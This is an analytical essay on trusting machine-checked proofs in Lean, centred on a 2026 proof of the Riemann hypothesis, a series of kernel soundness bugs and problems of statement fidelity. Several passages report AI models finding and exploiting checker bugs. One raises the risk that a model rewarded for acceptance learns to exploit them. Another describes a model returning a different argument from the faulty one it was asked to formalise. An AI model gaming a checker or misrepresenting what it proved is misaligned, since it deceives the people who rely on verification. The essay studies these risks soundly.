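Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, imagines that someone hands you computer files and says they contain a machine-checked proof of Fermat's last theorem. He thinks you can believe the theorem only through some experience of understanding, but the proof is too long to understand. So he suggests that you understand the checker instead. If you have read a simple checking program, can see that it accepts only valid steps, and find that it accepts the files, you have a reason to believe they contain a valid proof.

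You then have to decide whether the files prove Fermat's last theorem or something else. No program can decide this, because it means comparing a formula with what people mean by the theorem. But you only have to read the final statement, the definitions it uses and any assumptions, not the thousands of lemmas used to prove it.

A small checker helps readers only if it is shorter than the proofs they would otherwise have to read. Pollack recalls a remark by J Moore about NQTHM, an early proof checker. For years, anyone who wanted to believe everything NQTHM had checked would have done better to read all the proofs, because the program was longer. That changed only when someone used it to prove Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

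Even with a small kernel, a reader of a Lean proof still has to trust several things:

- The axioms, which are the assumptions the system starts from. Lean has three standard ones: roughly, that statements which imply each other count as equal, that related objects count as equal once someone has grouped them together, and that one can pick an element from any collection that is not empty. A dishonest author could add the conclusion as a fourth, or leave a gap and mark it with the word `sorry`. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and both tricks would show up in the list.
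- The kernel. One mistake there can be disastrous, because if the kernel ever accepts a proof of the statement `False`, anyone can use it to prove any theorem at all.
- The compiler and other supporting software. According to Lean's release notes (2026) for 21 August, a counter could overflow on machines with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. An attacker could have turned the resulting memory corruption into a proof of `False`.
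- The hardware. Pollack considers it unlikely that a fault in the machine or operating system would make a checker accept a bad proof, and "incredible" that independent systems would make the same mistake. A bug in the checker itself, however, goes wherever the checker goes.
- The statement, since a valid proof of the wrong theorem is no use.

The screen display can also mislead. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, with a screenshot in which Lean 4.33.1 appears to approve a few lines of gibberish. The company's researchers had found a bug in the function Lean uses to extract parts of a text. They stress that the kernel was not at fault, but someone who looked only for the check marks would have been fooled.

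Pollack mainly disagrees with Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, who argued in 1979 that people come to believe a proof only through a social process, in which mathematicians read it, retell it and use it. They thought a machine-checked proof could not gain credibility gradually in this way, so people would have to accept it on faith or not at all. Pollack agrees about the social process but thinks formal proofs can go through it too, if different people recheck them with different programs. The Riemann hypothesis later provided a much larger test of his proposal than he could have tried in 1997.

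### Whether a computer check is an experiment

Pollack was also responding to a debate about the four-colour theorem. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the theorem to nearly 2,000 map configurations and used a computer to test them all, which took more than 1,000 hours. Three years later, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* that nobody could survey this proof, meaning go through it all and see that it works. People believed the crucial part the way they believe the result of an experiment, because a machine had run a program and they had evidence that both were reliable. So in Tymoczko's view, either the theorem still had no proof in the traditional sense or the meaning of "proof" had changed.

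Tymoczko compared the computer to Simon, a Martian genius. Simon at first publishes ordinary proofs, but later justifies some steps with "Simon says" because the full arguments are too long to write down. The other Martians accept this because he has always been right. Tymoczko granted that people have better grounds for relying on computers than the Martians have for relying on Simon, but argued that in both cases an appeal to authority fills a gap in the proof.

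The philosopher Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need to survey a proof to find out whether it is correct, but a proof nobody can survey is still a proof. In his view, computers only add to the ways of checking. In the same year, Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that ordinary proofs contain calculations too. Someone who adds a column of figures by hand also relies on empirical evidence that they followed the method correctly.

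The debate then turned to whether computer output can give a priori knowledge, which is knowledge whose justification does not depend on observation. Burge argued in 1998 that it can. He extended his view of testimony to computers, so that people may accept what a computer reports unless they have reasons for doubt. In his view, eyesight plays the same supporting role in reading the screen as memory does in a long proof. Mark McEvoy similarly argued in 2008 that computer-assisted proofs can be a priori even though they may be too long to survey, the machine might make a mistake, and people have empirical evidence that computers are reliable.

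Pollack comes closer to Tymoczko. He hoped to show that believing a formal proof raises no new philosophical problems, and admits he did not quite succeed. The proof checker's hardware depends on physics, which nobody can confirm by thinking alone. Someone could formally verify the whole computer, but that proof would be too long to read and would need a proof checker, which was the thing in doubt. Conventional mathematics also depends on a physical system, the reader's brain, but he notes that people do not ask for a theory of the brain before they believe a proof they have followed. He calls it paradoxical that they demand more justification when a machine does the checking.

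Burge's condition about reasons for doubt matters more in practice than the label "a priori". Anyone who knows that Lean's kernel has had bugs has a reason for doubt, and needs to know which version of the kernel checked the proof, what else checked it, and whether the results agreed. These are empirical questions, even if the theorem is pure mathematics.

Formal proofs have since made the computer part of the four-colour theorem easier to trust. Appel and Haken's readers had to rely on programs written for that one problem. Pollack suggested proving formally that a testing program is correct and that a certain finite set of tests is enough, then running the program inside the proof checker. Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of this kind in 2005. A sceptic can still call the run an experiment, but it now relies on a general-purpose checker that other people have tested on many unrelated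 proofs.

Hales did the same for the Kepler conjecture. He had started work on a formal proof by 2003, the year his referees gave up on checking the computer calculations. Translating his existing proof took more than ten years. He and 21 colleagues finished in 2014 and published the formal proof three years later. They used two established proof checkers, HOL Light and Isabelle, to check the written argument as well as the calculations. Checking the inequalities alone took about 5,000 processor-hours.

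### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis directly in Lean. He had found it with an internal version of Claude. For numbers *s* greater than 1, the Riemann zeta function is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and mathematicians have a standard way of extending it to complex numbers. The hypothesis says that the extended function is zero only at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at numbers whose real part is 1/2.

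Alpöge published the proof on 20 November 2026, with a four-page note but no paper. According to a Japanese news report, HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, the note dates the start of serious work to 6 October and the main breakthrough to 15 November. The next day Alpöge and Claude extended the result to Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that help to describe the primes in evenly spaced sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as admitting that he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics".

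HeadTopics gives the length as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Someone who read one line a second without sleeping would need 201 days.

Eight days before the release, the Xena Project, which promotes Lean among mathematicians, published four criteria for judging an announcement that a proof has passed Lean, so nobody could have chosen them to suit Alpöge's proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities dated 21 November, explains how the proof met each one.

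They began with the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already in Mathlib, the shared library of definitions and theorems. Alpöge did not write it, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it there. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper, had also described it 16 months earlier.

The files also had to compile, meaning Lean could process them all without errors. Dozens of people reported doing this on their own computers and getting the same exported proof. If a fault in one computer had corrupted its output, the others would have been very unlikely to produce an identical file.

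Then the communities checked that the proof ended in the right theorem. An author could redefine a familiar name somewhere in the 17 million lines, so that the last line looked like the Riemann hypothesis but claimed something weaker. Volunteers therefore wrote the hypothesis in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib. Two tools, comparator and con-leche, found that this statement was the same as the theorem Alpöge had proved.

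Finally, several programs checked the proof itself. They read an export that contains the definitions, statements and proofs as plain data, so they never ran any of the author's code. Lean files can include programs that run while Lean compiles them, as the `grind` search does, and a hostile author could use one to tamper with the kernel.

According to the joint statement, the export passed Lean's official kernel, the checkers con-leche and con-ron, and several others that outsiders wrote in different programming languages. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of the checks. Drawing on this log, unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. These theorems include the versions of the Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, but the joint statement certifies only the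 Riemann hypothesis itself.

According to HeadTopics, the checker nanoda took 27 minutes 42 seconds, and con-leche took 3 minutes 15 seconds. Another checker, lean4lean, at first reached its limit on computing steps in five of the 175,187 files, but accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. By contrast, Hales's referees could not finish even after years of work.

The reports do not quite agree about the official kernel. The joint statement of 21 November counted it among the successful checkers, but *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report, notes that Sutherland's log still listed the kernel's recheck of the full export as running the next day. Someone else may have finished the same check, and unwire.hk reports that the kernel had already replayed all the files one at a time. This matters little to the case for the proof, because other checkers had accepted the full export.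 But readers who want to know exactly what had run by which date need both the log and the announcement.

### How independent the checkers are

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* makes the usual case for using several checkers, which is that people have written versions of the kernel in different programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Lean (2026) lists the official kernel in C++, nanoda and nanobruijn in Rust, and lean4lean in Lean itself. Anyone can submit a new kernel to a public website, where disagreements between kernels can expose bugs.

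This is a good argument about accidents, but it is weaker when an author deliberately looks for bugs, as an incident four months before Alpöge's release showed. The Collatz conjecture is that you will always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an incorrect disproof, produced with help from AI. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts that both Lean and nanoda accepted it.

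According to Lean's release notes for 28 July, Kumar's file exploited two unrelated bugs, one in nanoda and one in Lean's kernel, which skipped a check on certain nested definitions. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it on 28 July. The developers issued a fix within an hour, according to their account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

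Lean's developers fixed at least six faults between 22 July and 21 August that could have let a false proof through:

| Date of fix | Fault | What would catch a false proof that used it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Hostile code running beside the kernel could trick it | Checking with comparator |
| 28 July | The kernel skipped a check on nested definitions | An up-to-date version of nanoda |
| 21 August | The kernel could misjudge whether an expression was a statement | Probably lean4lean, but not nanoda |
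| 21 August | The result of a comparison could depend on earlier comparisons | nanoda |
| 21 August | A counter could overflow and corrupt memory | Kernels that do not use Lean's supporting software, such as nanoda |
| 21 August | Old versions of an arithmetic library made rare mistakes | Kernels that do not use that library |

Exporting a proof as inert data protects against the fault of 22 July, because the attack needed a hostile program running in the same process as the kernel, according to Lean's release notes for that day. But Lean's developers warn that exporting does not protect against other bugs, because the false step is in the proof data itself. Only a checker without the bug will catch that step.

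The fault that could make the kernel misjudge an expression casts the most doubt on whether a second kernel is an independent check, because nanoda accepted the same false proof, apparently for the same reason. People who write a second kernel usually work from the same description of Lean's logic and may also study the official code, so they can repeat a mistake even if they write all their own code in another language.

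AI models have become good at finding these faults. Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find the one fixed on 22 July. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find the fault in the comparisons, and an OpenAI agent then produced two false proofs that exploited it. Developers can fix the faults that models find, but a model rewarded whenever a checker accepts its proof might learn to exploit a bug without anyone asking it to. The official kernel's acceptance of a proof is therefore weaker evidence when the proof comes from an AI system than when it comes from a mathematician who has never thought about the kernel's code.

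Using more checkers makes such an exploit harder. The Collatz file needed one fault in Lean and another in nanoda. A false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have had to get past both of these, for which the summer's fixes were by then available, as well as lean4lean, con-leche, con-ron and the others. Using several checkers does not help if Lean's logic is inconsistent, because they would all correctly apply the same inconsistent rules. The con-leche and con-ron checkers address this problem with formal proofs that neither program can accept a false theorem if standard set theory is sound.

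As Pollack pointed out, someone has to check those proofs too, and the programs still need a working compiler and computer. The checks also overlap a little, since con-leche both compared the statements and checked the proof. Nobody has a sound basis for putting a number on the remaining doubt. It seems very small to me, because every program that accepted a false proof would need to have a fault, either its own or a shared one.

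### Whether the check settles the matter

The Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof. Understanding AI's report goes further and argues that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers have unnoticed bugs at once. That is nearly right, but the summer's record shows that this can happen when someone is looking for it, and the argument assumes that the formal statement means what it should. Hindustan Times more cautiously calls the result as close to a confirmation as anyone can offer for now.

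Others think a proof that nobody has read is worth less. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard was "super excited" by the news but found a proof from an AI system "slightly unsatisfying". He pointed out that no human yet fully understands it. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes the mathematician Eugenia Cheng, who does not consider the proof mathematics at all. She compares it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which would be a great achievement for helicopter technology but not for mountaineering.

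Maynard's and Cheng's complaint is about understanding, which a checker does not provide. Neither gives a reason to think that the Riemann hypothesis is false or that the proof has a gap. The Lean proof's soundness is better supported than that of most published papers, because a program has checked every step and anyone with a suitable computer can repeat the check without having to trust Alpöge or Claude. Still, the proof is not quite transferable in Easwaran's sense, since readers come to believe the theorem from the result of a computer run, not from considering the steps. It also seems to fall short of De Toffoli's standard for mathematical justification, which requires that trained people be able to grasp the argument, at least collectively. But unlike De Toffoli's imaginary Gianna, Alpöge has made every step available for others to examine, so the proof may yet meet that standard.

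The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not decided what to do. On 22 November its website still listed the problem as unsolved. According to unwire.hk, its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. In December the institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that "The rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era" and that discussions were continuing. IBTimes Australia reports that any award will have to wait until formal verification is complete. As of December, no journal had published a full account of the proof for human readers, so the two-year wait had not begun.

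## Whether the machine checked the intended statement

Every check in the previous section compared a proof with a formal statement. None of them could show statement fidelity, which means that the formal statement asks the same thing as the question people had in mind. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives a small example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the post that set out the four criteria for the Riemann proof. It amounts to this:

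```
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ n x y z : ℕ, 2 < n → x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n
```

In words, whenever *n*, *x*, *y* and *z* are natural numbers and *n* is greater than 2, *xⁿ* + *yⁿ* is different from *zⁿ*. This looks like Fermat's last theorem, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement is therefore false, and two more lines are enough to disprove it:

```
theorem fermat_was_wrong : ¬ FermatsLastTheorem :=
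  fun h => h 3 0 0 0 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
```

The symbol ¬ means "not". The proof assumes the statement, applies it with *n* = 3 and zero for the other three numbers, and uses Lean's arithmetic tool `norm_num` to show that the result is false. Every step is valid, so additional kernels would find no error. Someone who read only the names would wrongly conclude that a computer had disproved Fermat's Last Theorem.

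Buzzard's version is too strong, so anyone who tried to prove it would fail and would probably soon notice why. A statement that is too weak is harder to catch. Suppose the author excluded zero but mistakenly required *n* to be a multiple of 4. Mathematicians proved the case *n* = 4 centuries ago, and it covers all the other multiples, because *x*⁸ is (*x*²)⁴ and so on. Lean would accept the old argument as a proof of `FermatsLastTheorem`, although the statement left out most of the theorem. For a disproof, the danger is a statement that is too strong, since it is easier to refute.

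People have made such mistakes with famous problems. In January 2026 someone based a claim about the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, on a formal statement from a public collection. According to the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), a record of discussions among Lean users, Tomas Skrivan thought the statement was wrong. He remembered the collection as mostly AI-generated and asked whether any expert had checked it.

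### Two quantifiers in the Kepler conjecture

Careful authors can also prove something slightly different from what a reader expects. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, take an example from a 2017 note by N. Scharf about the book in which Hales laid out his proof of the Kepler conjecture for formalisation. Hales bounds the density of a packing inside a ball of radius *r* by π/√18 + *c*/*r*. Two statements fit this description:

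- For every packing there is a number *c* such that the bound holds for every *r*.
- There is a number *c* such that the bound holds for every packing and every *r*.

The two versions differ only in the order of "for every packing" and "there is a number *c*", much as "every lock has a key" differs from "one key opens every lock". Scharf observed that Hales proves the version in which *c* may depend on the packing. Kallel and El Louadi say the intended statement needs a single *c* for all packings.

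Suppose *c* = 10 works for every packing. Then no packing in a ball of radius 10,000 can exceed the greengrocer's density by more than 0.001. If *c* may depend on the packing, some packing might need a *c* of one million. Its bound in the same ball would be about 100.74, which is useless because a density can never exceed 1.

The difference does not put the Kepler conjecture itself in doubt. The density of a packing that fills all of space is the limit of its density inside a ball as the ball grows, and for any one packing *c* stays fixed while *c*/*r* shrinks to zero. Hales's version therefore still shows that no packing has a density above 74 per cent. It just does not give a single ball size beyond which the bound is informative for every packing. Hales had also openly replaced the usual definition of density with a statement about finite containers, and a reader needs a short informal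 argument to get from that statement back to the usual definition.

### Whether a machine could compare a formula with a question

James Fetzer argued in 1988 that formal verification of computer programs can only relate formal objects to one another. A proof can establish that a program's text satisfies a formal specification, but not how a physical machine will behave when it runs the program, because the connection between program and machine is not formal. Kallel and El Louadi apply the argument to mathematics, where a conjecture's meaning comes from papers, seminars, examples and use.

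Kallel and El Louadi use a regress to argue that nobody could, even in principle, mechanise the step of confirming that a formal statement S means the same as an informal question Q. A checker accepts only formal input, so someone has to write Q as a formal statement S′. The checker can then compare S with S′, but nobody has yet shown that S′ means the same as Q. A third formal statement would raise the same question, so at some point a person has to look at a formula and judge whether it means the same as Q.

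The regress shows that no formal proof can connect a formula to an informal question, as Pollack had already recognised, but not that a person has to make the connection. A proof checker requires both sides to be formal, whereas a language model accepts ordinary prose and can give an opinion on whether a formula matches it. That opinion may be wrong, but so may a specialist's, which is not derived from axioms either. If a fallible human judgement can end the regress, a machine's fallible judgement could too.

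Kallel and El Louadi anticipate part of this reply. Researchers test systems that translate mathematics into Lean on pairs of informal and formal statements that people have already judged to match or not. A good score on these tests cannot show that a new pair matches, just as a human expert's past success cannot show that their next opinion is right. A reader needs evidence that whoever compared the statements is reliable on questions of this kind, and that a second opinion is independent of the first. If a model misinterprets a conjecture when translating it into Lean, a copy of the same model may well accept the mistranslation.

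Programs can also gather evidence about a statement's meaning by testing what follows from it. A search through small numbers would refute Buzzard's version of Fermat's theorem almost immediately. A successful proof can also be a test. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of the finite simple groups. The final statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI systems wrote. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the library's definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

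This makes sense because the theorem says that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If one of the definitions described the wrong group, the real one would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. But a proof doesn't rule out a definition so loose that it lets in every finite simple group, because the theorem would then be trivial. Someone still has to read the definitions to check for that.

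### Ten results and 218 definitions

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI released ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, most of them on problems that had been open for decades. Each came with a Lean proof that had no gaps and used only the three standard axioms. OpenAI put the formal statements in separate files so that readers could examine them without opening the proofs.

Kallel and El Louadi measured the proofs at 20.6 megabytes and the statements at 55.6 kilobytes, so the part a person has to read is about a quarter of one per cent of the whole. The longest statement file is under 11 kilobytes. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* similarly compares the twelve main statements with the 249 pages of the written version.

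The twelve files contain 38 theorem statements and 218 definitions of their own to support them. A statement about arrangements of points on spheres has 60 definitions, and one about a group with an unusual property has 3. The statement about the closest vector problem, which asks for the point of a lattice nearest to a given point, has 40. The result, which matters to cryptographers, is that this problem is hard. The file uses its own definitions of Turing machines (idealised computers) and the class of problems called NP, and an error in any of those definitions could change what "hard" means.

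Kallel and El Louadi rightly recommend using library definitions wherever they exist, but their count does not separate the definitions that Mathlib already had from those it lacked. Buzzard attributes many of the long formal statements he describes to gaps in the available libraries, so OpenAI may have had to write its own definitions in some cases.

The release includes a file that records who reviewed the work, and the entry is "agent-reviewed". The only recorded reviewers were therefore AI agents, though Kallel and El Louadi concede that a person may still have read the statements. OpenAI's previous big result came in May, when one of its models disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. That time, on the same day, five mathematicians published a shorter version of the proof that they had checked themselves.

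Someone who reads a proof line by line has to understand the objects in it, and so usually notices if the theorem's statement is silly. When a kernel checks the proof instead, someone has to set aside time to check the statement. Suppose twenty people in the world can judge a certain kind of statement, each has ten hours a month to spare, and each statement takes forty hours. Together they can judge five statements a month, however many AI companies produce. Kallel and El Louadi admit that more mathematicians are learning Lean and that the number of qualified readers will rise over decades. But the number of claims can rise much faster, since OpenAI reports that computing for its model cost less than $2,000 per problem.

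### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

A group is a collection of operations, such as rotations, that one can combine and undo. Mathematicians can construct an object called a von Neumann algebra from any group. Different groups often have the same algebra, but in 1982 Alain Connes conjectured that this never happens to groups that satisfy two conditions. One is Kazhdan's property (T), which restricts how the group can act on certain spaces. The other is that the group has infinite conjugacy classes, meaning that for every operation *x* except the one that does nothing, *gxg*⁻¹ takes infinitely many values as *g* runs through the group. A counterexample needs two different groups that satisfy both conditions and have the same algebra, and OpenAI claims to provide one in its fourth result.

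Within a day, a critique appeared claiming that OpenAI's groups do not have infinite conjugacy classes. A mathematician at OpenAI publicly rebutted it, and other commentators found an apparent mistake in the critique's group theory. The critique looked machine-generated, and its author's institution seemed to exist only as a website. Some people asked language models which side was right. When Kallel and El Louadi wrote on 28 August, they knew of no specialist who had read the 223-line formal statement and publicly explained what it means.

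They classify the dispute as a problem of fidelity, but by their own description it should not be one. They report that the formal statement explicitly requires infinite conjugacy classes and defines them in the standard way. They say the remaining question is whether lemmas argued for one class of groups apply to the groups OpenAI constructed. But the kernel checks this, because it accepts a lemma's conclusion about a group only if the proof shows that the group meets the lemma's conditions. The Lean code and the written paper also don't need to describe the same groups, since a counterexample only has to show that suitable groups exist.

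So a critic who accepts this definition has to find a fault in one of the other 21 definitions, in how the statement combines them, or in the checker. A checker fault is worth ruling out because Lean's developers fixed several such faults on 21 August, three weeks after OpenAI released the files. An error found only in the written argument may mean the paper needs correcting, but it does not refute the formal theorem.

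Reading the definitions takes work. Property (T), for example, concerns all the spaces of a certain kind on which the group can act. Lean sorts its objects into levels, called universes, to avoid paradoxes, and OpenAI's definition covers only spaces at the same level as the group. In principle, a group could satisfy this definition but violate the condition on some space at a higher level. This looks harmless for countable groups, because if such a group violates the condition on any space, it also does so on a smaller space inside it that countably many vectors generate, and every space of that size has a copy at the lowest level. But a specialist should confirm this, and there are 21 more definitions to consider.

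The case against the conjecture now depends less on OpenAI's proof, because other counterexamples have appeared. By 28 August Kallel and El Louadi knew of two from other laboratories, both machine-generated. In August Zhou published _ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity_ (2026), which constructs two explicit groups with the same algebra. The paper describes OpenAI's groups in passing as having infinite conjugacy classes, which suggests that Zhou did not accept the critique but does not amount to an audit. *Lean Pool* (2026), an archive of Lean projects, lists a formal version of Zhou's counterexample as "conditional", presumably because it assumes some results without proving them.

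No specialist appears to have published an assessment of OpenAI's formal statement since. If the other constructions are correct, the original conjecture is false even if OpenAI's construction is wrong. Houdayer's narrower version, for a special family of groups called higher rank lattices, is a separate question.

### What a shared library adds

The Riemann hypothesis did not lead to a comparable argument, because its formal statement was already in Mathlib. The two tools that matched this statement to Alpöge's theorem could not check whether the statement itself was right. Experts in number theory had already judged that before there was a proof to defend, and they had no reason to make the statement easier to prove.

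Other people can also test a shared definition by using it. If Mathlib's zeta function were wrong, someone trying to prove a well-known fact about it would probably get stuck. HeadTopics reports that Sutherland tested Alpöge's proof in a similar way, by checking whether it could also be used to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 8,322 Mathlib files in his copy were identical to the official ones, so no one had altered a definition there.

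The amount of new material a reader has to judge varies enormously from one claim to another:

| Formal statement | What it adds to Mathlib |
|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Nothing |
| OpenAI's counterexample to Connes's conjecture | 22 definitions in 223 lines |
| OpenAI's closest vector result | 40 definitions |
| Classification of the finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of definitions |
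| Hodge conjecture (a proposed statement, without a proof) | Over 10,000 lines |

The Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes so many lines to state because Mathlib does not yet define the concepts it uses. Once experts have vetted the definitions written for it, anyone who later claims a proof can use the same statement. This takes less work than vetting new definitions for each claim, although a mistake in a shared definition would affect every theorem that depends on it.

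### Code that covers part of a paper

Sometimes the formal statement is accurate but is not the paper's main claim. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code. In about 38 of these cases (13 per cent), the code does not state the main theorem. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, and Buzzard thinks it simply released what it had. But anyone who saw the paper in a list of results "with Lean code" could easily assume that a machine had checked the conjecture.

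A mismatch can be harder to notice when the formal statement covers part of a paper's claim. Another of the papers claims a counterexample to Kaplansky's direct-finiteness conjecture. In ordinary arithmetic, *ab* = 1 implies *ba* = 1, and the conjecture says that this also holds in certain algebras made from a group and a system of numbers. By an earlier theorem of Elek and Szabó, the counterexample would also imply that the group is not "sofic", which roughly means that finite rearrangements cannot approximate it. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) notes that the Lean statement leaves out this second result, so a reader can take the counterexample from the Lean proof but has to rely on Elek and Szabó's theorem for the second.

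Authors can prevent this confusion by listing what the code proves. *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026) has a table that matches each formalised statement in the paper with its Lean version. It marks the main theorem "as stated" and explains where others differ. In one definition, each point of a network must have at least seven connections in the Lean version but only five in the paper. According to the paper, every random network it uses has more, so the difference does not matter. Readers can check this explanation much more easily than they could find the difference themselves.

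### Five physicists and the Yang–Mills problem

Kallel and El Louadi want journals to name a person who has read the formal statement and takes responsibility for its meaning. OpenAI arranged something similar for its claim about Yang–Mills theory, the framework physicists use for the forces between elementary particles other than gravity. *Report on the Status of the Yang-Mills Millenium Prize Problem* (Douglas, 2004) summarises the official prize problem as proving that the quantum version of this theory "exists and has a mass gap". A mass gap means there is a smallest possible mass above zero. "Exists" is much harder to formalise than the Riemann hypothesis, because a mathematician first has to decide which properties make something a Yang–Mills theory. According to Ecosyste.ms, one public Lean collection's author gave the collection's own Yang–Mills statement two stars out of five for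 completeness.

OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that a model had proved existence. In a passage quoted in Woit's *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, OpenAI said the model had finished a written proof on 9 September and the formal version on 16 October. The written proof ran to 1,147 pages and the Lean code to about a million lines. OpenAI asked the Nobel laureate David Gross to form a committee to examine them, and he recruited Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (Троицкий вариант — Наука, 2026) describes their backgrounds. Jaffe had co-written the official description of the prize problem with Edward Witten. Douglas had recently formalised a physics derivation, and *Axioms for physical reasoning* (Douglas, 2026) lists its physical assumptions so that outside reviewers and numerical calculations can test them.

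The committee concentrated on the statement. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported on 3 November that they were checking whether its definitions matched standard usage in physics and mathematics, and whether the Lean code agreed with the written version. Mint reports that they declared themselves satisfied on 10 November, though they did "not claim to fully understand" the 1,147 pages. Leaving the proof to the kernel while people check the statement is reasonable if the kernel has checked the proof.

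Douglas and colleagues first disclosed in the committee's statement of 25 November that the theorem OpenAI originally offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They had to write stronger tests, which OpenAI's submission passed. Lean's kernel would have accepted the original theorem, so a reader who relied on that check alone would have believed something it did not establish. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests.

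Woit accepts that OpenAI has a formal theorem but denies that it solves the existence half of the prize problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* he quotes Jaffe and Witten's description of the problem, which says "We specifically exclude weak-existence (compactness)" unless other techniques establish properties of the result. To construct the theory, mathematicians start with approximations and improve them without end. A compactness argument shows that some of the approximations settle to a limit, but not that all of them do or that there is only one limit. In the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, …, the odd-numbered terms have the limit 0 and the even-numbered terms have the limit 1. HeadTopics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* says that OpenAI's paper states that it does not claim to prove that the limit is unique as the volume of space grows, or that the theory has a mass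 gap.

The exclusion leaves some room for disagreement, because Jaffe and Witten allow a compactness argument if the author also proves enough about the limit, such as the mass gap and the standard axioms. Woit says that OpenAI has proved neither a mass gap nor anything comparable. The committee's stronger tests may partly meet the requirement, but its statement of 25 November does not discuss the exclusion, even though one of the people who wrote the exclusion is on the committee. Until the committee discusses it, an outsider has good grounds to believe that OpenAI has constructed a version of pure Yang–Mills theory, but weaker grounds to believe that this is half of the prize problem. Witten called the result a "very important milestone" and guessed that a proof of the mass gap was still far off.

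On 25 November the committee also released the rest of OpenAI's material, marked as unassessed, with a list of the problems it already knew about. The 1,147 pages cover two further theories, one of quarks and one that OpenAI had announced as "a unified completion of the Standard Model of particle physics". In *The Shepherds Release the Flock* Woit calls the committee's assessments of both highly incomplete. He points out that the second theory has no Higgs field, which gives particles their masses in the Standard Model, and concludes that the theory has nothing to do with that model. If he is right, even a perfect Lean proof would not make the announcement correct, because the theorem would be about a different theory.

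## What a checked proof tells its human readers

Even when the formal statement correctly expresses the theorem, the Lean proof may use a different argument from the written proof published with it. The kernel checks only the Lean code, so a reader can have excellent grounds for believing the theorem but no assurance that any particular paragraph of the written proof is correct.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, give an example that takes a minute to check. The claim is that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They wrote a deliberately faulty proof, which says that the polynomial has a double root at −1 and a single root at 1, and therefore

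*x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 = (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² ≥ 0

because neither factor is negative. At *x* = 0 the left side is 1 and the right side is −1, so the factorisation is wrong. The factor *x* − 1 is also negative there, so the reason given for the inequality is wrong too. In the correct factorisation, the double root is at 1:

*x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 = (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1)

A square is never negative, and neither is *x* + 1 when *x* is at least −1, so the claim is true even though its proof is faulty. Bastounis and colleagues gave that proof to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model returned a proof that used the correct roots, and Lean accepted it. A reader told only that the proof had passed Lean would have believed the false factorisation in the original.

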